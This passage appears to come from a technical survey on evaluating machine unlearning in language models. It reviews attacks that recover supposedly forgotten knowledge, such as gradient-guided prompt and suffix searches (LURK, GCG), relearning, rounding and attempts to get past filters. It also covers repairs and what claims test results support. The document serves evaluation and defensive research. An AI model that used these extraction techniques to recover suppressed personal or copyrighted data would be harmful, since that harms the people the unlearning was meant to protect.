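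The unlearned model scored lower than Llama 2 on Familiarity in every extraction test that measured it, so the unlearning had some effect well beyond the training text. The added-context and relearning results are hard to interpret because both tests give the model information about the books. The summaries name Ron, Hermione and Voldemort, and a name copied from one would look like recovered knowledge to a judge who hadn't seen the summary. The relearning test trained the model on sentences from the books. Llama 2 still scored higher after the same training, so the unlearned model had not regained everything.

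The trivia result is the most damaging because the test required no attack. Lynch and colleagues suggest that Familiarity is unusually favorable to this unlearning method, since a high score requires the distinctive terms that the method trains the model to avoid, while the two-option questions required only an "A" or "B". This can't be the whole explanation, because the unlearned model did slightly better than Llama 2 on short-answer questions, which often require a distinctive name. The change from continuing a story to answering a question may also have mattered.

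Testers should therefore start with ordinary questions in a format that differs from the training format. Trivia questions take little effort to write, and they gave stronger evidence against the original verdict than the two jailbreaks did. If the developers had included them in the first evaluation, they would have had reason to doubt that verdict before anyone searched for adversarial inputs or examined the weights.

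To test the model's knowledge of related subjects, Lynch and colleagues wrote roughly 50 prompts each on English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films. They highlight the loss of knowledge about mythology and film production. The general tests in the first evaluation could not have revealed this damage because none covered subjects so close to the books. However, a developer who wants the model to forget everything about Harry Potter might count the loss of film knowledge as a success.

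### Testing the text with access to the weights

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the released model, using gradients to search for prompts. They elicited 57% of a set of Harry Potter texts from Llama 2 and 50% from the unlearned model. They also measured the adversarial compression ratio, which compares a text's length with that of the shortest prompt that produces it, and found nearly as much memorized text after unlearning as before.

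This measure detects exact wording much better than general knowledge. In a separate experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase 100 famous quotations, and the share that counted as memorized by Pythia-1.4B fell from 47% to 11%. The Harry Potter result is therefore good evidence that strings of text survived unlearning, but weaker evidence about whether the model could still explain the plot.

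They also compared the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers to questions about the books. After unlearning, the right answers were less likely than before but still clearly more likely than the wrong ones (p = 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). However, some of the wrong answers may be so implausible that even a model trained without any text about the series would give them a low probability.

When Schwarzschild and colleagues asked questions in Russian, the model answered correctly. They say that Lynch and colleagues observed the same thing, but Lynch and colleagues interpreted their own translated results as a sign that unlearning had carried over to other languages. The two findings are compatible, since a model can score lower on average and still answer some questions correctly. The published Russian examples are also fairly easy. Two of the three questions mention the Harry Potter books,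 and much of what the answers add is that J. K. Rowling wrote them. One answer also identifies Snape as a teacher at a school of magic.

### LURK's automatic search

In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) extended the testing to new models. They applied Eldan and Russinovich's method, task vectors, gradient ascent and NPO to four base models, then searched for leaks with an automatic method called LURK. LURK adds a string of tokens to a question and revises the string by greedy coordinate gradient for up to 200 steps. It stops when a judging model finds at least one reference unique to Harry Potter that was not in the question.

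The table shows the percentage of 251 prompts that produced such a reference. To and Le report no leak rates for gradient ascent and NPO, which badly damaged all four models' ability to write.

| Base model | Before unlearning, no search | Eldan and Russinovich's method, no search | Same method, LURK | Task vectors, no search | Task vectors, LURK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
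| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 84.9 |

The 0.04% figure is probably a misprint for 0.4%, since one prompt out of 251 is 0.4%. Task vectors damaged OPT-2.7B and the smaller Llama 2 so severely that their low leak rates do not count as successful forgetting.

To and Le conclude that unlearning may conceal knowledge instead of removing it. The columns without a search show incomplete forgetting in the two strongest models. The increases after the search are harder to interpret, because LURK optimizes the added tokens to make the model write a phrase that contains the name "Harry Potter". The judge is instructed to count that name as a leak if it was not in the question, so some successes may require no knowledge of the books.

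OPT-2.7B gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. It produced no Harry Potter references before unlearning, yet LURK found them for 5.2% of prompts after Eldan and Russinovich's method was applied. The rate for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the base model Eldan and Russinovich used, was only 8.4%. The rates above 50% for the larger models are much less likely to be false alarms. References can also be factually wrong. One published success mentions Quaffles, a real Quidditch term, but says that a team has four players instead of seven.

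To and Le had a model that was not trained on the books, ICLM-7B, but did not report its LURK leak rate. They used it only to calculate a forget-quality gap, which is zero when a model matches ICLM-7B on the books. The smaller Llama 2 had a gap of 0.77 before unlearning and 1.29 after Eldan and Russinovich's method, so by this measure unlearning moved it further from ICLM-7B.

The opposite happened with Llama 3.1. Task vectors gave it a gap of 0.006, which To and Le describe as near-perfect unlearning, but it leaked on 46% of the prompts without any search. The rest of ICLM-7B's training also differs from that of the other models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the books. Running LURK on ICLM-7B would have been a more useful control.

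### A book or a body of knowledge?

Eldan and Russinovich set out to imitate a model retrained on everything except the forget set, but they also claimed to have erased Harry Potter-related content in general. These aims conflict because a model retrained without the books would still know a lot about Harry Potter from reviews, fan sites and news about the films, including that Hogwarts is a fictional school. Naming Hogwarts is therefore a leak only under the second aim. The unlearned model's description of Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director is a sign of excessive forgetting under the first aim, but is what the developers wanted under the second.

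Eldan and Russinovich's synthetic discussions and encyclopedia-style entries make the intended scope wider than the novels, but leave its limits unclear. They defend the remaining leaks as "wikipedia-level knowledge" that people could have without reading the books. This defence is reasonable if the claim is that the model has forgotten the books, but weak if the claim is that it has forgotten the whole subject. They also acknowledge that the method may remove more than intended, and suggest restoring related knowledge by further training.

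*MUSE* (2024) puts the original novels in its forget set and material from a Harry Potter fan wiki in its retain set. This split between the books and writing about them makes sense if a publisher objects to a model that recites the text. However, *MUSE* also tests forgetting with questions that GPT-4 wrote from the novels. The wiki probably answers some of these, so a model could answer them correctly using knowledge it was supposed to keep.

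If the model must forget the whole subject, the number of connected facts is another problem. Wang, Niu and colleagues extracted 1,862 entities and 4,122 relations from the seven books. In Qwen3.5-27B, they found an average of about 20 ways to reconstruct each of 200 target facts from other facts.

Small models now make a better control possible. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models with a billion weights each, one trained on web text and all seven books and the other on the web text alone. Testing the second model can show how much a model of that size learns about Harry Potter from other sources. That model may still reveal too much for someone who wants the subject gone. For this reason, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) that a retrained model is an unreliable standard and that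 developers should instead guarantee limits on unwanted outputs.

Such a guarantee still requires someone to decide which outputs are unwanted. Shostack uses Russinovich himself as an example. Russinovich is known for discovering a hidden program on Sony's music CDs and for the book *Windows Internals*. If a model connects the discovery with the book but never gives his name, it is unclear whether the model has forgotten him.

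## Repairing the model and testing it again

When a tester finds an input that makes the model reveal a fact it was supposed to forget, adding that input to the forget set and running unlearning again will probably block the input but may do little to remove the fact. Patil and colleagues' defence, which trained on five paraphrases of each fact, failed when an attacker used different ones. A string found by a gradient-guided search is an even poorer training example, because the next search can produce another string.

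Wang and colleagues dismiss this repair without testing it, because writing out every rewording of every question and answer would take too much labour. That objection is weaker now that a language model can write thousands of paraphrases quickly. The evidence against the repair comes from edits to single facts with five paraphrases each, so a much larger and more varied set might work better. The alternatives are meant to work without a full list of rewordings.

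### PERMU: training on what the model predicts when it can't recognize the subject

For each example in the forget set, Wang and colleagues' own method, PERMU, estimates what the model would predict if it didn't recognize the subject of the question.

1. The program marks the tokens that name the subject, such as an author's name.
2. It adds random noise to the embeddings of those tokens, which are the lists of numbers that the model looks up for them. The rest of the question is intact, so the model still predicts a grammatical answer, but usually not the right one.
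3. It also runs the original question without noise.
4. It subtracts a fraction of the original prediction from the disturbed one:

target = p_disturbed − C × p_original, with C = 0.1.

5. It trains the model to match this target when it reads the original question, and adds ordinary training on the retain set.

Suppose a model completing a sentence about an author's genre gives "French" a probability of 0.90 and "historical" 0.01, but gives them 0.20 and 0.15 when noise is added to the author's name. Each target is the noisy probability minus a tenth of the original one, which is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11 for "French" and 0.15 − 0.001 = 0.149 for "historical", so the wrong answer now has the higher target. Wang and colleagues put the noise on the subject because they found that the model's output was roughly twice as sensitive to changes in those tokens as in others. Eldan and Russinovich also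 trained on generic predictions, but they needed a second model and a list of replacement terms to produce them.

The table gives the probability (%) of the right answer to rephrased questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, for LLaMA2-7B.

| Authors to forget | Prompt only | Best other method | PERMU | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.0 | 29.1 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 64.2 | 53.4 | 30.1 | 12.3 |
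| 20 | 64.5 | 41.2 | 38.0 | 12.1 |

Using the prompt-only model as a rough substitute for the base model, PERMU closed the whole gap to the retain-only model for two authors, about two thirds of it for ten, and half for twenty.

PERMU's advantage largely disappears on other kinds of hard question. On ZsRE, it gave the right answer a probability of 57% for reversed questions and 70% for one-hop questions, compared with 55% and 68% for ULD, an older method, and 17% and 19% for the retain-only model. PERMU may do poorly on reversed questions because they name a different subject, so the noise added in training never affected the tokens these questions depend on. This can't explain the one-hop results, because those questions still name the original subject.

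A developer can strengthen PERMU by raising C. In a test with the smaller Phi-1.3B and two authors to forget, raising C from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the probability on rephrased questions from 23% to 12%, while general usefulness fell only slightly, from 50.1 to 47.7. At C = 0.3, the probability was under 3%, probably less than a retain-only model would give, and usefulness fell to 39.7.

The usefulness score can hide damage to knowledge close to what was unlearned. After LLaMA2-7B had unlearned ten authors with PERMU, its overall usefulness was higher than the retain-only model's because it did better on real authors and world facts. But its answers about the other fictitious authors had an overlap score of 84, compared with 92 for the retain-only model and 95 after gradient ascent.

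### Adversarial training: unlearning against an opponent

A developer could keep searching for leaks and retraining the model on them until none turn up. Adversarial training builds this loop into unlearning. It treats unlearning as a game between an attacker, who tries to make the model give the forgotten answer, and a defender, who changes the weights to prevent it.

Searching for a new string of tokens before every update would take too much computation. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, let the attacker change the model's internal states instead. They reason that any adversarial prompt must work by disturbing those states, so a defence against the disturbance should cover prompts that nobody has written. In slightly simplified notation, the problem for gradient ascent is to find weights θ that

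minimize, on average over the forget set, the maximum of log P_θ(a | q, δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ κ.

Here q is a question, a is the forgotten answer, and δ is a list of numbers that the attacker adds to the model's hidden state. Without the limit κ on the size of δ, the attacker could probably make the model produce almost any text, as with soft tokens.

For each batch of examples, the attacker takes six gradient steps to find a δ that makes the answers more likely. The defender then holds that δ fixed and updates the weights with gradient ascent or NPO. Yuan and colleagues call these two methods AdvGA and AdvNPO. They add δ at the fourth layer. Adding it to the embeddings gave no benefit, and the later the layer after the fourth, the closer the results were to those of ordinary NPO. A small random δ, with no attack steps, also improved forgetting somewhat, so part of the gain may come from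 training with noise rather than from the attack.

The researchers tested the method on RWKU's questions about famous people. On the benchmark's fixed adversarial questions, the model's answers had an overlap score of 35.3 with the right answers after NPO and 12.0 after AdvNPO. They also ran their own automatic search on ten models, each made to forget a different target. The search uses greedy coordinate gradient to find a suffix that works on many questions.

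The suffixes raised the overlap score by up to 15.25 points against ordinary NPO. Yuan and colleagues say this recovered the knowledge in 55.2% of questions, but 55.2 appears to be the average overlap score under attack, and that score was already about 40 without any suffix. Suffixes tuned on the base model worked almost as well as those tuned on the unlearned model, so if the base model is public, an attacker can prepare suffixes without querying the unlearned model.

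The same kind of search raised the score roughly half as much against AdvNPO. AdvNPO therefore resists suffix attacks better, but suffixes are a weaker attack than the prefixes Łucki and colleagues used. A retest with a prefix, or with brief relearning, would show more about whether AdvNPO had removed the knowledge.

### What happens to neighbouring questions

Covering more in-scope inputs usually means losing some hard out-of-scope ones. Yuan and colleagues measured this with RWKU's questions about subjects close to the forgotten person. The table shows how much Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers overlap with the right ones. A good method should lower the first score and leave the second unchanged.

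| Model | Questions to forget | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with retain training | 46.3 | 76.5 |
| AdvNPO with retain training | 21.4 | 70.5 |

Adding the opponent to NPO lowered the score on the forgotten questions by another 25 points and the score on the neighbouring ones by 12. With retain training, it lowered the forgotten score by the same amount but the neighbouring score by only 6 points. The loss on neighbouring questions therefore depends on the method and isn't fixed by the size of the scope.

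Yuan and colleagues report the loss relative to ordinary unlearned models, which had already lost some neighbouring knowledge. On neighbouring questions, AdvNPO scored 28% lower than the base model, or 20% lower with retain training. Its reasoning score fell only from 41.0 to 39.3, so a developer who ran only general tests would have missed most of the damage.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the opponent to gradient ascent lowered the forgotten score by 42% and the neighbouring score by 41%, which looks like general damage around the target rather than better forgetting. The results also don't include a retain-only model, so it's unclear whether AdvNPO's 15.5 is above or below what a model that had never read about the person would score.

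### Changing only some of the layers

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, try to limit the damage by leaving most of the model alone. Their method, FOM-UL, gives each layer the score

Sig = ‖gradient of the loss on the forget set‖ / (‖gradient of the loss on the retain set‖ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that changing the layer should affect the forgotten material much more than the retained material. FOM-UL starts with a few high-scoring layers and freezes the rest. It makes the forgotten text less likely, pushes the model's predictions on forgotten prompts away from the base model's, and trains as usual on the retain set. If the model still reproduces too much forgotten text, FOM-UL unfreezes the next layer and continues.

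Concentrating the changes should also help them survive rounding. On Llama-3.2-1B, 5.6% of the weights that FOM-UL updated changed enough to count as crossing a 4-bit rounding boundary, compared with 0.9% for NPO. Rounding would therefore still erase most of FOM-UL's changes.

The table gives each overlap score with the forgotten text, from 0 to 100, and the share of adversarial prompts whose replies scored above 30. Before unlearning, the clean score was 58. LUNAR is the activation-steering method that Au and colleagues also attacked.

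| Method | Clean prompts | Adversarial prompts | Adversarial leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 42.4 | 50.5 | 42.8% |
| NPO with retain training | 20.6 | 31.0 | 28.4% |
| LUNAR | 12.8 | 24.2 | 19.8% |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 17.8 | 11.6% |

FOM-UL's leak rate was 8.7% on clean prompts, 10.3% on paraphrases, 10.9% on other question templates and 11.6% on adversarial prompts. The clean rate was thus three quarters of the adversarial rate. The adversarial prompts put the question inside fixed texts of four general types, such as role-play, and did not adapt to the model's replies. Storing the weights at 4 bits had a larger effect, raising FOM-UL's clean score from 12.4 to 24.4.

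These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Llama-3.2-1B's scores before unlearning are identical on four different datasets, down to the standard deviations, which is hard to explain except as an error. The paper also names TOFU's "World Facts" as the material to forget, although TOFU uses that set to check what a model retains. It gives no leak rate for a model trained only on the retained data, so some of the 11.6% could be lucky guesses or stock phrases.

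### Filters around an unchanged model

A filter leaves the knowledge in the weights and blocks replies that would reveal it. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) put several simple filters on the output of a Llama-2-7B model that had learned about all of TOFU's fictitious authors. The table gives the results for forgetting ten authors.

| Filter | Forgotten questions blocked | Retained questions answered correctly |
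|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked if the reply concerns a listed author | 97.5% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, asked the same | 99.5% | 9.9% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 99% | 99% |
| Search for the authors' names | 94% | 100% |

The second filter is an extreme example of the harm a wide scope can do. It blocked more of the questions about the forgotten material than any other filter, so a tester who looked only at that column would choose it, but it also blocked about nine tenths of everything else. The better filters blocked nearly all the plain questions without blocking much else.

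A name search would have more trouble with hard questions, because it can miss a reply that never names the author. With 20 authors to forget, it missed 8% of even the ordinary questions. Thaker and colleagues assume that users may be curious but won't adapt their questions to get past the filter, so their results don't show how well it would withstand a search like REBEL.

They also tried instructing the model to behave as if it had never known the subject. This roughly halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity with Harry Potter but did not change its replies about TOFU's fictitious authors. It also lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

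Their case for filters depends on who has access to the weights. If a developer has already published a model that contains someone's personal data, nobody can withdraw the data from the existing copies. If the developer offers the model only through an online service, users see only its replies, and a filter could protect the data just as well as changing the weights would. Their argument is reasonable for a chatbot, but a filter doesn't help a developer who wants to publish the weights after unlearning, or who has to show that the data is gone. A filter's refusals can also reveal what the developer wanted to hide, as they did in Au and colleagues' search.

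### Designs that prepare for deletion

A developer who expects to be asked to make a model forget something can make that easier before training starts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* describes a design, called NULLs, that gives each source of training text its own set of neurons. A source can be a single article, a publisher or a group of related documents.

Some neurons in each layer form a shared backbone and are active for every document. The others form a pool of "sinks", and each source is assigned a small selection of them by a random-number generator seeded with the source's name. A fact that appears in only one source tends to end up in that source's sinks, because updates from other documents disturb the sinks much less than the backbone. Facts that appear in many sources are repeatedly reinforced in the backbone. To make the model forget a source, the developer stops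 using its selection of sinks, which requires no further training.

In one experiment, a model with a billion weights was trained on about six million Wikipedia articles, each treated as a separate source. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts that only that article had supplied and preserved facts that other articles shared. The results were close to those of retraining without the article. By contrast, when NPO and gradient ascent were used to remove an article from a standard model, the model lost shared facts at about the same rate as facts found only in that article. This is a second measured case of unlearning methods removing hard out-of-scope knowledge, a loss that NULLs largely avoided.

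In a tougher test of the Harry Potter version, a gradient-guided search for short prompts extracted about as much of the books' text from the model with the Harry Potter sinks off as from a control model trained without the books. Fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest no faster than it taught the rest to the control. By contrast, a standard model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within ten steps. No other repair described here has passed both an adversarial search and a relearning test against such a control, but this test covered only one set of books and a small model.

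NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general tests, about the same as the 55.5% for a standard model of the same size. Its main drawback is that the developer has to define the sources in advance. A request to forget a person mentioned in thousands of articles does not match any one source. The paper leaves that problem open, along with how to fine-tune such a model into a chatbot without mixing the sources again.

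Publishing the weights creates another problem, because switching off a selection leaves the sinks in the file, and someone who knows the source's name and the code could switch them on again. The developer can instead set those neurons to zero permanently. But in the Wikipedia model each article uses 100 of 8,000 sinks, so about 75,000 articles share each sink. Deleting one article this way would remove about 1% of every other article's sinks on average. Deleting 80 would remove about 63% of the pool (1 − 0.9875⁸⁰), and with it much of what the model had learned from articles that were meant to be kept.

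### Filtering the training data

The developer can also leave unwanted text out of pretraining. This produces a retain-only model, so there is nothing to unlearn and no suppressed knowledge for a search to find. It works only for text the developer identifies before training.

A model may still be able to answer questions about a source even if that source was perfectly filtered out of its training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, the retrained model still preferred the right answer for some facts that appeared only in the missing article, apparently because it could infer them from related text. To remove those facts too, the developer must filter out the related text, which also removes some knowledge that the model should have kept. The developer therefore faces the same choice of scope as in unlearning, but before training.

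| Repair | When the developer must choose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the leaking inputs | After finding a leak | Another unlearning run, perhaps after every search |
| PERMU | After training | Marking the subject of every example, and some loss of retained facts |
| Adversarial training | After training | Six attack steps per update, and a larger loss on neighbouring questions |
| Layer-selective unlearning | After training | Little computing (about 20 minutes for Llama-2-7B), but weak evidence so far |
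| Output filter | At any time before users get access | A check on every reply, with the knowledge still in the weights |
| NULLs | Before pretraining | A new architecture, with sources fixed in advance |
| Filtering the data | Before pretraining | Finding all the text, and retraining for later requests |

A developer can combine these methods, for example by adding a filter to a model that has unlearned the material. The tester should test the model with and without the filter, since the combined result doesn't show how much each part contributes.

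### Testing the repaired model

Rerunning the old leaking inputs shows only whether the repair stopped those leaks. To learn whether it did more, the tester can keep some leaks out of the repair. Suppose a search found leaks for 40 facts. The developer trains the model on the leaking inputs for 20 of them, and the tester checks all 40. If the leaks stop for those 20 but continue for the others, the repair has blocked particular inputs without fixing the weakness shared by all 40.

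The tester should then run a new search from scratch on the repaired model, with the same budget as before. Inputs tuned on the old model may fail on the new one simply because the weights have changed. At least one search should also differ from any used in the repair. For AdvNPO, this could be a search for prefixes made of ordinary tokens.

The developer should also leave some types of question out of the repair entirely. If the developer trains on paraphrases and aliases, the tester can use reversed questions, translations and multi-step questions. This matters because PERMU's advantage on rephrased questions in TOFU and ZsRE did not carry over to reversed ones.

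The tester should keep the same controls, sampling settings and judge, and retest the unlearned model from before the repair alongside the repaired one. The old retain-only model is still the right comparison unless the repair added new facts to the forget set. The tester should also repeat the rounding and relearning tests, and ask the hard out-of-scope questions again to see how much the repair worsened the model's answers.

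The more times a developer repairs and retests a model, the more likely it is to pass by luck. If each useless repair has an independent 5% chance of looking like an improvement, a developer who tries ten has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one that does. The tester should therefore keep a final set of facts, types of question and search settings hidden from the developer, and use it only once, on the model the developer intends to release.

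## What may be claimed when the test is over

After a test, someone has to turn the results into a claim that a regulator, publisher or customer can rely on. Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Imperative*, found no widely accepted standard for measuring, verifying or guaranteeing unlearning in language models. They distinguish evaluation, which measures how well a method meets its aims, from verification, which certifies the result with a bounded guarantee. Most tests of unlearned models are evaluations.

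The table lists five claims, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has forgotten the answers to the plain questions | For each fact, the model reveals no more than the retain-only model does, at the sampling settings users will have | Every other wording |
| It has forgotten the answers to ordinary hard questions | The same comparison on stated kinds of question, fixed in advance | Other kinds of question, and rare leaks |
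| A stated search found nothing | The search method, access and budget, and a success with the same search on a model that still has the knowledge | Other searches and larger budgets |
| The weights yielded nothing to stated tests | Rounding, deleting weights, reading layers and relearning, each with a control | Other ways of reading or changing the weights |
| The model is equivalent to one never trained on the data | Actual retraining without the data, or a proof | Whatever a model can learn from the remaining data |

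Only the last claim implies the others. A model can pass a test of its weights and still reveal the information when asked an ordinary question. For example, Patil and colleagues could no longer read some facts from the middle layers, but paraphrases still recovered them. A developer who wants to make a claim about the weights therefore also has to test the model with questions.

Passing question tests is weak evidence that a model's weights no longer hold the knowledge. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic researchers examined 23 models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge and retained almost none of it by standard tests. Fourteen of the models still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they used to answer correctly. Some of these preferences could be luck. The researchers also partly restored the knowledge by changing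 a few dozen of about 460,000 artificial neurons, which is stronger evidence that it had remained.

### What a clean set of questions supports

The limit that a clean run of sampled paraphrases puts on the leak rate also holds for other questions drawn independently from a stated source. If n of them produce no leak, the tester can be 95% confident that the leak rate for that source is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

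which is about 1% for 300 questions. The limit depends on several conditions that are easy to overlook.

The questions have to be independent. If the 300 questions are 30 wordings of each of ten facts, and a fact leaks either in every wording or in none, the tester has only ten independent observations. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% of facts.

The judge also has to recognize leaks. If it misses one leak in five, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

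A clean run is also unlikely when the scoring produces false alarms. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the judge found leaks in almost 24% of the retain-only model's answers, so the tester has to estimate the difference between that model's apparent leak rate and the unlearned model's. If both rates are 24% on 300 questions, the unlearned model's true rate could still be nearly six percentage points higher. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 10,000 questions for each model. Comparing the two models' answers question by question can narrow it with fewer questions.

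Even a true leak rate of 1% may be too high, because if users ask a million such questions, the model would leak about 10,000 times. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million questions without a leak.

### Why a failed search gives no such limit

The calculation above requires a random sample of what users would type. An adaptive search doesn't provide one, because it chooses each input based on the results of earlier ones. A tester who tries 4,000 inputs in such a search and finds nothing therefore can't use 4,000 as the sample size in the formula.

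A search is meant to test whether any input can make the model reveal the forgotten material. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them worked, random sampling would in practice never find one, but about 10³⁵⁰ such strings would exist, and a search with a useful signal might reach one in minutes. Plain GCG failed against models trained with RMU because it had no such signal, and Enhanced GCG then succeeded on the same kind of model.

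A tester can still put an upper limit on the search's own success rate. If the same search, with the same budget, fails on each of 60 facts chosen at random from a larger forget set, the tester can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 5% of the facts in that set. This limit doesn't apply to other people's searches, which might succeed on every fact in the set.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a model has lost a fact if the search usually succeeds when the fact is there. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has lost a fact or only suppressed it, and the search recovers 80% of facts known to be suppressed. After a failed search, the probability that the fact is still there falls from 50% to about 17%. But the 80% has to come from a control model, such as one trained to refuse, and the unlearned model may suppress knowledge in a way that makes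 this search much less effective.

Reports of successful searches need the same details. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives a recovery rate of up to 84.3%, the figure Gupta and colleagues report for RMU. Without the base model's 87.5%, readers can't tell that the RMU model had apparently forgotten very little in the first place. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes the finding more carefully, as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

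### Why passing adversarial tests is necessary

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* why it is not enough for a developer to show that the unlearned model is close to a retrained one in its weights or average accuracy. They count unlearning as successful if nobody could distinguish the models it produces from models that some training process could produce using only the retained data.

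Under this definition, a model does not have to be close to one particular retrained model. A network with random weights would fail any test of usefulness, and its weights and outputs are nothing like a retrained model's, but it qualifies because it has no information about the deleted data.

Similar weights and similar average error on ordinary inputs can't rule out a large difference between two models elsewhere. Goel and colleagues prove that, for some data, two simple networks can have arbitrarily similar weights and almost the same error on ordinary test examples, yet differ almost as much as possible in their error on adversarial inputs. The same two networks also differ as much as possible in fairness, measured by the gap in accuracy between groups.

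Their alternative is to plant something in the forget set that a model could not have learned from the retained data. In their interclass confusion test, the researcher

1. takes training examples from two classes, for instance cats and dogs, and swaps their labels,
2. trains a classifier on all the data, including the mislabelled examples,
3. has the unlearning method remove the mislabelled examples, and
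4. counts how often the classifier still confuses the two classes, both on the removed examples and on new ones.

If much more confusion remains than in a model trained without the mislabelled examples, the method has not removed their influence, even if it passed other tests. The test showed, for example, that methods that change only a network's last layer remove just a small part of what the network learned from the deleted data. A method must pass the test to support the claim that it can handle every deletion request, but passing isn't enough to establish that claim, because the planted confusion might be easier to remove than other information.

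The researcher has to introduce the confusion before training, so the test can evaluate an unlearning method but not an already released model. TOFU's invented biographies serve a similar purpose for language models.

### What formal guarantees cover

Exact retraining supports the strongest claim because the forgotten data play no part in producing the new weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as equality between the distribution of models that the unlearning method produces and the distribution that retraining produces. Agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish this equality. If the distributions are equal, no question, search or test of the weights can recover anything that it could not also recover from a retrained model.

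As with filtering, this guarantee covers only the documents the developer found and left out. If the same address appears in another document, the retrained model may learn it from there.

Differential privacy offers a weaker guarantee that can be cheaper to use. It limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, A the training process, and R any set of possible results. Training is ε-differentially private if

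P[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ R].

Suppose a model trained without someone's record has a 0.001 probability of giving that person's phone number in reply to a certain prompt, averaged over the randomness in training and sampling. With ε = 1, training with the record can raise that probability to at most 0.0027. With ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula's upper bound exceeds 1 and sets no limit. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) report in *DP2Unlearning* that the inventors of differential privacy recommend an ε of no more than 1 and consider values above 10 too weak.

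The limit holds for whatever anyone later does with the weights, provided they don't use the protected data again. Unlike any finite set of tests, it therefore covers prompts that nobody has thought of, as well as rounding or deleting weights.

DP2Unlearning uses differential privacy to prepare a model for later deletion requests. The developer first trains a protected base model, either by replacing informative phrases in the text, mostly noun phrases, with randomly chosen words of similar meaning, or by limiting each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise to every update. When a request arrives, the developer fine-tunes this model on the retained data. Al Mahmud and colleagues report results similar to full retraining with about half the computation.

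The guarantee has several limits.

- The developer has to build it in before training, so it can't help with an existing model.
- Fine-tuning after a deletion request must start from the protected model. A copy that has since trained on the unprotected text no longer has the guarantee.
- It protects records, not facts. If ε is 0.5 for each document and 20 documents mention a person, the combined limit is e¹⁰, which is practically none.
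- Training with added noise allows a small probability, δ, that the limit fails.

Al Mahmud and colleagues consider exact removal "overkill" for complying with privacy and copyright law. In their view, the model only needs to lose identifying or verbatim details while keeping the general meaning.

### The model and the product around it

A chatbot can reveal information that its model has forgotten, because the product may also search documents, store earlier conversations or reuse saved answers. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted secrets in 50 conversation histories and then tried to delete them. With one model, when they deleted only the original records, the worst-affected part of the memory still revealed 20% of the secrets, because summaries of the conversations survived. Rewriting the summaries reduced this to 11%, and deleting everything reduced it to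 zero.

The reverse can also happen. In another experiment that Xu and colleagues review, a medical assistant no longer retrieved any of the deleted records from its memory, but its model still answered 73% of the questions it was meant to forget. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge.

A claim of forgetting should name the parts of the product it covers. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, a product passes only if every declared route to the information stays below a leak threshold fixed in advance, under every declared attack and at every declared time. The product must also remain useful and keep its unrelated behaviour. A developer can't turn a failure into a pass by leaving out the component that failed. The claim also needs a date, because later training or a restored backup can bring the information back.

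### Personal data

For personal data in the EU, the most relevant standard is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* from the European Data Protection Board, which works to keep the application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) consistent across Europe. The opinion concerns when a whole model counts as anonymous, not how to carry out one person's erasure request, but its tests are a reasonable guide to what a developer should show about that person.

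The EDPB considers a model anonymous if, for every person whose data went into training, there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model or of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Assessing both likelihoods requires considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The EDPB sets no percentage threshold for "insignificant". It lists factors to consider, including the cost and time needed, the additional information someone might have, and both current technology and its likely development.

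Several of these requirements go beyond a test with questions.

- The assessment has to consider direct access to the model, so an output filter is not enough.
- An average over many people is not enough, because the risk must be insignificant for each of them.
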